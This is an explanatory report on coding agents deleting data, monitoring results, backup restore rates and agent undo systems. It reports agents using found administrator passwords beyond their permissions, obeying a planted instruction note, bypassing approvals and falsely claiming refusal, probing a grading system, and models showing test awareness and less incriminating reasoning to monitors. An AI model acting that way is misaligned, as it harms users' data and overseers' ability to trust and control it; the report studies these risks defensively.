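| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Severity 3, the level for deleting cloud data without approval, also covers disabling monitoring, disguising actions to get around security controls and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Severity 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received a severity-4 flag. The four examples OpenAI published of Astra's severity-3 flags involved taking a secret key, weakening a deployment safeguard, bypassing access controls and granting an automated helper excessive permissions. None was a deletion, so unapproved deletions may account for only a small part of the 0.063%.

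The monitor might also have missed deletions caused by honest mistakes, such as a badly quoted path, because it checked for behaviour such as recklessness or exceeding the user's instructions. And because OpenAI replayed only one turn per task, the figures don't measure the risk over a session with many turns.

The gap between the two models is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. Astra also showed more awareness that it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning revealed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags.

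The simulation seems to have been fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The earlier simulation that compared Sol with GPT-5.5 gives some further support, because severity-3 actions rose by a similar amount when OpenAI's staff used Sol for real work. The staff and their systems may differ from customers', so OpenAI treats these figures mainly as a signal about internal risk.

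The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI separately tested the models in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources that made mistakes likely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests, over 20 times its rate of severity-3 flags on the Codex tasks, even though those flags cover many other kinds of behaviour. Astra took none, and neither did Sol when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for approval. The 2.9% is useful for comparing models, but it would be a poor estimate of how often ordinary users lose data.

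### Anthropic's share of irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude based these judgements on the context of each call, such as the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' data by hand. It also couldn't tell whether some actions were real or part of a test.

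Context of this kind is a weak basis for judging whether someone can recover deleted data. The PocketOS agent called its deletion irreversible when a usable copy still existed, and a classifier given the same conversation could easily have made the same mistake. It could also make the opposite mistake with an action that looks routine, such as overwriting a spreadsheet that has no other copy. The 0.8% is therefore better evidence of the kinds of action agents take than of how much data is unrecoverable.

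Most irreversible actions are also presumably intended, such as when a company has an agent email replies to customers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in the sample, so the share for coding agents alone could be higher or lower than 0.8%.

The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If every task took 100 calls and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks would include at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that percentage.

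Anthropic also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. It reports this figure separately from the share of calls that were irreversible. If safeguards were as common for irreversible calls as for others, about 1,600 of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample would have come from agents with no apparent safeguard. The real number could be much lower if developers concentrated safeguards on irreversible actions.

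### How a small share becomes many events

Even a 0.8% share can amount to many irreversible actions when people use these agents heavily. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and reported average use of 20 hours a week. The calculation below applies the 0.8% to a group of that size. It assumes, purely for illustration, that an agent makes one tool call per minute and that one irreversible action in 10,000 is a mistake.

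| Step | Result per week |
|---|---|
| 235,000 people × 20 hours | 4.7 million hours |
| × 60 tool calls an hour | 282 million calls |
| × 0.8% irreversible | About 2.3 million irreversible actions |
| × 1 mistake in 10,000 | About 226 irreversible mistakes |

This would be nearly 12,000 irreversible mistakes a year, among a fraction of one company's users. If one irreversible action in a million were a mistake, there would be only about two a week. The number of mistakes depends mostly on the error rate, which neither of Anthropic's studies measured.

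We can't tell from public reports which error rate is closer to the truth. Zhong and colleagues found 158 confirmed incidents across 13 harnesses in about two years. That count is consistent with a very low error rate, but also with a much higher one if few people report incidents.

Growing use of coding agents can also cancel out improvements in the models. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. If Astra halves the rate of severe misbehaviour while people give agents twice as many tasks, the number of incidents stays about the same.

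### Data that would connect damage to recovery

The number of permanent losses is, in principle, a product of four quantities:

**permanent losses = agent actions × share that can destroy something × share of those that are mistakes × share of mistakes that nobody can repair**

| Quantity | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | Usage figures from individual companies | A total across companies |
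| Share that can destroy something | Anthropic's 0.8% | Information about existing backups |
| Share of those that are mistakes | OpenAI's severity-3 flags | A separate count of deletions in real use |
| Share of mistakes that nobody can repair | The 40% from Zhong and colleagues | Cases that nobody reported |

Multiplying the published figures together would be meaningless because they come from different products and periods and measure different things. A useful estimate would require tracking the same actions from the command to the final state of the data.

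Hosting companies are well placed to estimate how often agents delete databases by mistake. A company with a soft delete can count the databases deleted with agents' credentials and the deletions that users cancelled. Suppose it records 10,000 deletions in a month and users cancel 40. At least some of the 40 were probably mistakes that people caught in time. The company could then ask a random sample of the customers behind the other 9,960 whether they had meant to delete the data. This would also find people who noticed a mistake too late, including those who never complained.

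Harness makers could do the same for files, though Hapuarachchi found that they seldom publish measurements of their recovery features. They could sample sessions in which an agent deleted or overwrote something, then ask the users a week and a month later what was missing, what they got back and how long it took. To learn how much backups help, they would also need to record which copies existed before the damage and whether the agent's credentials could have deleted them.

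## How often backups restore when they are needed

The number of an agent's mistakes that become permanent depends partly on how often backups work. Published success rates range from 15% to 98%, mostly because the surveys count different things.

### What counts as a successful restore

In a 2022 talk, *How Can We Make Data Integrity Easy?*, the Google engineer Ratnapala repeats a distinction common among engineers, that people need restores rather than backups, and recovery rather than restores. For the web shop, this distinction gives four outcomes that surveys often fail to separate.

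| Outcome | What it means for the shop | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The backup job finished | The program reported success at 02:40 | The file may be empty |
| The files could be read | The orders load into a database | The checkout may lack a key it needs |
| The system ran again | Customers can place orders | Getting there may have taken three days |
| The shop met its objectives | It reopened within its RTO and lost no more work than its RPO allows | Effects outside the database remain |

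Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* uses the strictest standard. It judges a recovery test by data integrity, RTO and RPO, and includes testing the whole application on the restored data. This is the most useful definition of a successful restore, but hardly anyone publishes figures for it. Researchers can also report the parts separately, as *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) does for backup availability, exact restoration, a health check, lost work and delay.

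The same data can take much longer to restore from one backup than from another. In *Modeling and Simulation of Data Protection Systems for Business Continuity* (2025), 531 GB took about 3 hours to restore from a local copy and 38 hours from an archive. The archive restore would miss a 24-hour recovery time objective (RTO) even if it recovered every file.

Finished backup jobs are the easiest outcome to count, but they reveal the least about whether backups restore. *Intent-driven scheduling of backup jobs* (2025) uses records from the backup company Veritas, covering 26,142 machines in September 2024. About 3,400 jobs a week failed because their allotted time ran out. If each machine ran one job a day, that would be about 2% of jobs. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining jobs produced a backup that could be restored.

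### What ransomware victims report

Most recent figures on real restores concern ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Some of the publishers have a commercial interest in the results. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) uses a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne carried out for Sophos, which sells security products. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) comes from a backup company, and BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low* covers a survey by OpenText, which also sells backup software.

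JIPDEC, a Japanese organisation that promotes the use of IT, published a web survey of 1,107 companies with at least 50 employees. Japan's National Police Agency questions organisations that report attacks, and the Saitama Prefectural Police published some of the results in leaflets.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, early 2026 | 1,214 organisations with encrypted data, in 17 countries | How they got the data back, with several answers allowed | 66% used backups, 48% paid and 2% got nothing back |
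| Veeam, 2026 | Ransomware victims among more than 900 security leaders | How much of the affected data they recovered | 28% recovered all of it, and 44% recovered less than three quarters |
| JIPDEC, January 2026 | 507 Japanese companies that had suffered ransomware | What harm it caused | About half chose unrecoverable loss of data or damage to data |
| OpenText, in BetaNews | Victims among nearly 1,800 IT and security leaders | Whether they fully recovered their data | 15% had |
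| Japanese police, first half of 2025, in a Saitama leaflet | Victims who had reported an attack | Whether they had backups and could restore their data | About 95% had backups, and about 15% could restore |
| Japanese police, 2024, in a Saitama leaflet | Victims who had reported an attack | The same | About 90% had backups, and about 26% could restore |

Sophos asked victims, "How did your organization get the data back?" The 66% who used backups therefore includes those who recovered only part of their data that way. Since 98% got some data back, at least 16% must have both used backups and paid the ransom. Some of them may have paid because their backups were incomplete. The third who didn't use backups may have had none, lost them in the attack or found it quicker to pay. Over seven yearly surveys, the share using backups has ranged from 54% to 73%.

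The Veeam figures come closer to measuring restore success, but they count a company that recovered 99% of its data as not fully recovered, the same as one that recovered 10%. According to ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*, the average victim recovered 72%. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Of the victims that had increased their budgets, 40% recovered everything, compared with 16% of the others, so the overall rate of 28% implies that the two groups were the same size. In that case, 39% of victims would have recovered less than three quarters of their data, but the reported figure is 44%. Some of these percentages may have a different base.

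JIPDEC combined two kinds of harm in one answer, so the half it reported may include companies that later repaired the damaged data. Its sample also looks unusual, because about 46% of the companies reported ransomware, while Japan's National Police Agency recorded only 226 cases nationwide in 2025. The gap may be because many victims don't go to the police, or because some respondents counted older or minor incidents.

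The police have no commercial interest in backups, but their sample is small. Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026) reports 123 cases for the first half of 2026, seven more than a year earlier. The 15% for the first half of 2025 therefore represents at most about 17 organisations, and the fall from 26% could be partly chance. Companies that quickly restored everything may also have been less likely to report the attack to the police.

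Reported recovery times differ just as much. In the Sophos survey, 55% of victims had fully recovered within a week and 83% within a month. Jiji reports that restoration took more than a month in over half of the Japanese cases. Sophos included victims whose data the attackers failed to encrypt, which probably explains some of the gap.

Neither Sophos nor Veeam measured whether victims met their own recovery objectives. Veeam found that 90% of security leaders were very or extremely confident of meeting their recovery time objectives (RTOs), then contrasted this with the 28% who recovered all their data. Veeam acknowledges in its full report that its outcome measures are not identical to RTO performance.

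### Why an agent's mistake is different

Ransomware attackers try to make recovery fail. Japan's National Police Agency says they search the network for backups, often encrypt those too, and erase logs before they leave. According to the Saitama leaflets, victims could not restore mainly because their backups were encrypted. A coding agent that drops the wrong table usually isn't trying to prevent recovery, but its credentials may let a single command delete the backups too.

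Recovery from an attack also takes more work than recovery from an agent's mistake, because staff have to find out how the attackers got in and make sure that restored machines are clean before reconnecting them. After a mistake, the session log may show exactly which command did the damage and when. Backups that the agent didn't touch should therefore restore more often, and faster, than the ransomware figures suggest.

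But some differences make agents' mistakes harder to repair. Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, whereas many people who have lost files to an agent were working alone and had no backup. Ransomware victims can also sometimes recover their files by buying a decryption key, which isn't an option when an agent has deleted them. Nobody has measured these effects, so there is no sound way to convert a ransomware figure into one for agents.

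There is less evidence on ordinary restores. Digitalisation World's *Half of IT decision makers have had to recover data* reports a survey by Apricorn, which sells encrypted storage drives. About half of the respondents had needed a backup, and some of them could not recover all their data.

Keepit (2026), another backup company, used its customers' 2025 activity logs instead of asking them what they remembered. About 90% of restores were downloads of a single file. An agent overwriting one document is probably closer to these cases than to a ransomware attack. But Keepit's main findings cover which restores customers started, not how many gave them what they needed.

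### What public auditors found

Auditors, who don't sell backup products, check whether organisations are prepared. The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *2-Year Summary of Security Controls in Selected State and Local Entities* (2026) covers 13 state agencies, a school district and a city. Seven of the 15 did not substantially comply with security standards, and the problems included staff failing to write, maintain or test recovery plans. The audits generally covered ten areas of security, so those seven would not necessarily have failed to restore their data.

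Past audits by the Washington State Auditor's Office found that agencies usually had procedures for backing up data but did not consistently test whether they could restore it. Even fewer agencies had a current, tested plan for recovering whole systems.

Michigan had about 370 recovery plans in July 2024 and required agencies to store test results with each one (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, 2025). Counting the tests that met their objectives could in principle provide a success rate, which would be more useful than another survey about confidence.

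### Why restores fail

IDC (2025) gives one of the few breakdowns of the causes of permanent data loss, from a February 2024 survey associated with Zerto, which sells disaster-recovery software. Of 56 organisations that had permanently lost data, about a third (only about 19) cited problems with their backups, including corruption by ransomware, faults in the backup system, and lost or damaged tapes. IDC also treats a 96% success rate in "backup/restore operations" as a minimum, but that figure doesn't separate successful backups from successful restores.

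A readable backup may not be enough to restart a system. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of ransomware recovery in manufacturing, groups the problems into missing dependencies, misplaced trust in backups or accounts, unsafe reconnection and a lack of operational capability. Similarly, the web shop's staff may be unable to reach the account that holds the backup if they log in through a service that is also down.

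Keepit found that customers tested the recovery of identity systems, which control logins, a quarter as often as the recovery of productivity systems such as email and documents. A company could therefore have tested restoring its documents but not the logins people need to open them.

### Testing restores

A restore test loads a backup somewhere other than the live system and checks that the application works with it. Google advises teams to test recovery continuously as part of normal operations and to set an alert for when a test fails to report success. It suggests checking that the backup is complete, that the team has enough machines for a restore, that the restore finishes in a reasonable time, and that it doesn't depend on something the team can't always reach, such as a tape vault with limited opening hours.

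Keepit reports that nine in ten of its enterprise customers had validated bulk recovery. Euro Security's *2026 Annual Data Report on SaaS Data Recovery* (2026) reports that smaller organisations are less likely to have done so. Well-publicised outages did not lead Keepit's customers to test more.

Passing an occasional restore test is weak evidence that backups work. If a company's backups restore only 70% of the time and each test is an independent trial, the company would still pass four quarterly tests in a row 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A nightly test like Grigorev's is much more informative. If 1% of restores failed, the company would get through a year without a failed test less than 3% of the time.

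A backup job that breaks tends to stay broken, so real faults are often not independent. This makes frequent testing more valuable. A nightly test catches the fault the next day, but a quarterly test could miss it for three months. By then, a team that keeps seven nightly copies would have no good ones left. Even a nightly test doesn't show whether an agent could delete the backups.

### How much extra copies help

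Suppose the shop has three copies, each of which restores 70% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases, so at least one restores in 97.3%.

Now add a 10% chance that one cause destroys all three, such as an agent with credentials for the account that holds them. At least one copy then works in 0.9 × 97.3% = 87.6% of cases. The chance of losing everything rises from 2.7% to 12.4%. In general, for *n* copies that each restore with probability *p*, and a probability *c* of a shared cause that destroys them all:

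**chance that at least one copy works = (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)**

| Copies | Independent failures only | With a 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 91% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 89.8% |

If the shared cause can destroy every copy, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 90%, however many copies there are. Moving one of the three copies out of the agent's reach helps more than adding two in the same account. If the shared cause can then destroy only the other two, the chance rises to 94.6%, compared with 89.8% for five copies in the same account.

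The calculation assumes that the 70% excludes failures from the shared cause. If the shop's measurement included them, each copy must work about 78% of the time when the shared cause is absent, and the result for three copies is 89.0%.

Backups can fail for several unrelated reasons, as GitLab's backup methods did, or from a single cause. At DataTalks.Club, one command removed every snapshot that Grigorev could see. Losing an encryption key that all the copies share would also be a single cause.

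The 70% is only an illustration, and no survey provides a reliable figure to replace it. The published percentages can't be averaged, because they measure different outcomes in different groups of victims. None describes restores after mistakes by coding agents. The ransomware surveys do support the weaker conclusion that having a backup often doesn't lead to a full recovery. A system's own record of realistic restore tests is a better guide than any general rate.

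## Experiments on what decides the damage

Kaya and colleagues used a script to compare the same mistake with and without a backup on four databases, a comparison that surveys of restores don't make. They then gave small AI agents ordinary tasks on nine databases. In October 2026, before the main runs, they registered their hypotheses and decision rules, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Only three of the seven hypotheses met those rules, and two of the three did so largely because of how the researchers had set up the comparison.

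Both parts of the study used the same invented shop. Every 50th record in its production data carried a legal-hold mark. The researchers recorded a permanent loss if any of these protected records was still missing or wrongly altered after they tried the database's own recovery procedure.

### The same mistakes with and without a backup

The 22 scripted mistakes included dropping a table, deleting or updating too many rows, and running a staging clean-up on production. Not all of them applied to every database.

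| Database | Backup | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without it | Mistakes that caused permanent loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Base copy and log of changes | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | Dump and log of changes | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | Dump and log of changes | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | Copy of the database file | 15 of 17 | None |

Without a backup, all but a few mistakes did lasting harm. Those few either changed only accounts and permissions or ended in a successful rollback. The backups followed each vendor's documentation and restored all the protected rows that were lost, whether recovery began immediately or after ten minutes.

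This confirms that the documented recipes work, but it doesn't show how often backups work in practice. The researchers took each backup just after loading the data and changed nothing before the mistake, so there was no recent work to lose. A real shop that used the SQLite recipe would lose every order since the last backup. The scripted mistakes were database statements, which presumably couldn't affect the backup files. At DataTalks.Club, by contrast, one command deleted the database and every backup that Grigorev could see.

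### Agents on nine databases

In the agent part of the study, the researchers ran 9,468 trials without a prepared backup, so they could undo a mistake only with what the database keeps by default. The agents could run database statements, list tables and write a report, but had no shell. Their tasks included freeing disk space, cleaning up staging and fixing a failing report. The systems included MySQL, the message-streaming system Kafka and the search engine OpenSearch.

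The main comparison used four models and 12 tasks, with 432 trials per database at each permission level. The table gives the number of trials that lost protected rows.

| Database | Before recovery | After recovery | After recovery, original rows only | Original rows, reduced permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
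| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 | Has no user accounts |

Permanent loss therefore ranged from zero on Cassandra to about 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. Agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra about as often as on most of the others, but Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and those snapshots restored everything. The snapshots are normally stored on the same disks as the data, and they don't cover changes to individual rows. An update caused the one permanent loss on Cassandra, which happened in a trial with reduced permissions.

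ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, but its documentation describes no undo for emptying a table or deleting rows. The researchers tested recovery within seconds, so someone who noticed a dropped table hours later would be less likely to recover it than the results table indicates.

The zero for Cassandra comes from a recovery test that Kaya and colleagues added after seeing their first results. They replayed the agents' commands on Cassandra and ClickHouse and then tried to recover the data. The replays reproduced the original damage in 193 of 194 cases, so the result is probably reliable.

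The ranking of the other databases is less reliable. The trials repeated a small set of tasks, and after the researchers allowed for this, the plausible range for MySQL's 15% was 7% to 25%. Permanent loss also varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%, as it did between databases. The models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, so MongoDB's figure may be low partly because the agents couldn't use it.

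In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, kept in the same database as the original. The shop lost no orders in these trials, but it lost the copy it would need to recover from a later mistake. A backup table inside the production database is easy to mistake for clutter. In 154 of the 215 trials, the user had listed the tables the application needed, leaving out the backup, and asked the agent to remove everything else. In the other 61, the agent dropped the copy to free disk space.

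### What reduced permissions prevented

The researchers repeated the tasks with accounts that could read and change rows but, on most of the databases, could not empty or drop whole tables. This eliminated the loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka but hardly changed it on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. On Valkey, nearly all the losses had come from commands that empty a whole database, which the new account couldn't run. On the four databases where losses hardly changed, the account could still delete rows, as many applications need to. In the disk-space task, when the database blocked an attempt to empty or drop a table, agents deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

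Many of the remaining losses happened because agents followed a planted support note, in which the researchers had instructed automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse, agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time.

The researchers had also left an administrator's password in a settings table. Agents with reduced permissions found it in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the user had requested but the agent's own account could not make. Two of those 24 trials ended in permanent data loss. The PocketOS agent similarly used a token it had found. In both cases, reduced permissions protect the data only if the agent cannot get a stronger credential.

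At least 20% of the trials with damage ended without a usable report of it, mostly because the agent had used up its 15 turns. Kaya and colleagues therefore advise comparing the database with its earlier state to find out what needs restoring.

The agents ran on six small open-weight models that fit on one laptop and are far less capable than the models in Claude Code or Codex. The smallest model caused permanent loss in 12.0% of trials and the largest in 12.7%, so size made no clear difference within this range, but this is weak evidence of a frontier model's error rate. The findings about recovery are more likely to apply to frontier models, because a snapshot restores a dropped table whichever model dropped it. The study also does not cover deletions through a hosting provider, which caused the losses at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

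### Whether agents leave the user's work alone

OpenAI has tested much stronger models on a narrower problem. It noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the session. To correct this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for not reverting them, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI also built a test of whether models preserve such edits and avoid destructive actions.

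It later added a harder test, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without disturbing the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
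| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first column shows progress. An earlier model had scored 66%, according to thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, which also points out that 88% is still 12 points short of a perfect score. But progress hasn't been steady, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 on a similar test after OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions one such instruction, to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

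GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions more often than its predecessor but was worse at undoing its own work. Leaving an unfamiliar edit alone is easier than working out later which of many changes the agent made. OpenAI also trained its models to undo their own changes, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports the first large gain. GPT-5.5 still preserved the user's work in only slightly more than half of the test cases, which were deliberately hard. It is therefore safer for users to commit their own changes before asking an agent to undo its work.

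### Vague instructions

Many accidents begin with an instruction that doesn't identify exactly what to delete. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. The versions differed in how clearly they described the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or production systems. Five combinations of harness and model carried out the tasks in isolated containers, with no approval prompts.

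In 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required. The range in the abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, is higher because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, it did exactly what the user wanted 67.9% of the time when the instruction named a unique target. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of these runs.

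Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread and nobody could undo it (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). If current agents behave this way too, a team can't expect an agent to be more careful with a database that has no backup. However, this part of the experiment varied only a few words of the instruction, and the models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4, were not the strongest available.

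Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question instead of guessing in about 40% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 did so in under 2%. The rate also depended on the harness. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The study included no attempt to repair the damage, some of which would be trivial to reverse, such as the deletion of a branch that a colleague still has.

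### Damage done during repairs

A team may well ask an agent to repair a broken system, and the agent could destroy what the repair needs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of harness and model on 12 such jobs, with three attempts at each. The jobs included recovering a database, repairing a storage array and removing a crashed server from a cluster.

One job involved a SQLite database whose latest changes were still in its write-ahead log. Opening the database could make SQLite discard the log pages needed for recovery. An agent therefore had to copy the log before looking at anything, but 13 of the 18 combinations failed to take this kind of precaution at least once. A filter for dangerous commands would be unlikely to help, because opening a database is usually the obvious first step.

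In tasks on Cassandra clusters, agents took more drastic shortcuts: they deleted live copies of data or wiped a server to force it to rejoin the others. A wiped server may then look healthy even if it had held the only good copy of some records. Checks that the system worked again passed 91.5% of the time, while checks that the repair would last, for example through a restart, passed 80.9% of the time.

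Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the command logs they had kept. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%), but only three were destructive file operations, and in 22 the agent was trying to look at the grading system. About 3% of attempts (16 of 515) included at least one flagged command. The review was incomplete and didn't count the SQLite mistake as a destructive command, so the true share of harmful commands is probably higher.

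### Why one clean test proves little

With three attempts per task, a benchmark will usually miss an uncommon mistake. If an agent causes damage in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, then:

**chance that *n* runs show no damage = (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, the chance of not seeing it is 98% in one run, 94% in three runs and about 36% in 50 runs (0.98⁵⁰).

| Damage per run | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
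|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | 0.02% | 18 |
| 2% | 98% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

The 16% in the first row is a measured rate. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 simulated office and IT tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and compared the database before and after each run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. No model caused damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs.

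Across 13 model-task pairs that sometimes caused damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. For five more pairs, from models that Khurdi had held out, the average was 57.5%. The study's plan required eight held-out pairs.

"Damage" here includes more than lost data. In the task that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, the agent was supposed to wait for a board to approve a change. Someone can reset the changed field in seconds, but the agent has still bypassed the approval. In other runs, a model deleted records. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then said it had refused, so a test based only on its messages would have counted those runs as safe refusals.

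By the same arithmetic, if *n* runs cause no damage, the highest damage rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Fifty runs without damage rule out rates above 5.8%, and 1,000 rule out rates above 0.3%. When OpenAI replayed past Codex work with GPT-6 Astra, it found serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of tasks. At that rate, it would take about 4,750 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, which is why a test for misbehaviour this rare needs tens of thousands of tasks.

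But repeating one task many times only measures the risk of that task. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so it makes sense that none failed in every run. In the database study, by contrast, all three repeats of a task had the same outcome, permanent loss or not, in 94% to 96% of cases. The most destructive model lost data in 12% of its trials. If those losses had been spread randomly across tasks, its three repeats would have had the same outcome only about 68% of the time. For that model, testing different tasks would have revealed more than further repeats.

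In real use, an agent soon performs more tasks than it did in any test. If a team gives an agent 200 tasks that each carry a 2% risk of damage, the chance of at least one accident is 98%. A team that has seen 50 clean runs therefore still needs a backup that the agent can't delete.

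## Undo systems built for agents

Restoring last night's backup to undo one bad command can also erase the rest of an agent's work from that afternoon. Harness makers and researchers have built undo systems that track the agent's work step by step. They use "rollback" for three operations that repair different things.

| Operation | What it brings back | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the session | The agent's conversation and plans at an earlier point | Files, databases and everything outside the harness |
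| Restoring local state | Files, and in some systems running programs | Remote databases, cloud resources and sent messages |
| Compensation | Nothing, but a new action offsets the old one | The original action and whatever people did in response |

Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's checkout code and then tests it by charging a customer €40. Restoring the session removes the rewrite from the agent's conversation but leaves the new code on the disk. Restoring the files brings back the old code. Neither returns the €40, which the shop has to refund.

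Few researchers work on undo systems for agents. *Always-On Agents* found that 27 of the 435 works it covers (6%) expose some kind of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct a fact in the agent's memory, so fewer than 27 can offset an effect outside the agent. The survey mainly covers agents that keep information between sessions, so the 6% isn't the share of coding harnesses with an undo command.

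### What checkpoints in coding harnesses track

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps copies of edited files for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

These checkpoints cover only edits that the agent makes with Claude Code's own editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, written for developers who build agents on the same software, lists three such tools, Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding can't restore it. CodeBuddy, another harness, has the same gap. Its *Checkpointing (Beta)* gives `rm`, `mv` and `cp` as examples of commands that checkpoints don't track. Checkpoints like these would not have reversed a hard git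 reset or the deletion of a home directory.

When Claude Code restores a project to an earlier state, it usually doesn't undo edits by sub-agents, or changes that the user or another session made to files the current session didn't edit. It also skips files that are links to a file stored elsewhere. If a project's settings file is a link, the restore brings back the old code but keeps the agent's new settings. Claude Code then warns that it skipped some files. Anthropic tells users to keep using git for permanent history.

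### Holding file changes back until the user commits

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It tracks what a command does to files, whatever the command's wording, so it also covers the shell. A session works like this:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts changed files in a separate store and records deletions without carrying them out. The agent sees the changed version, but the real files stay as they were.
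2. If the command tries to open a file that needs the user's permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that file or folder, and change the rule later. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in case returning was itself a mistake.
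4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself.

The permission step is necessary because reading a secret can't be undone. By default, YoloFS asks before a command opens anything in the user's home directory. If an agent had run `rm -rf "$HOME"` under YoloFS, the user would probably have seen a prompt first, and the real files would have survived until someone committed the deletion.

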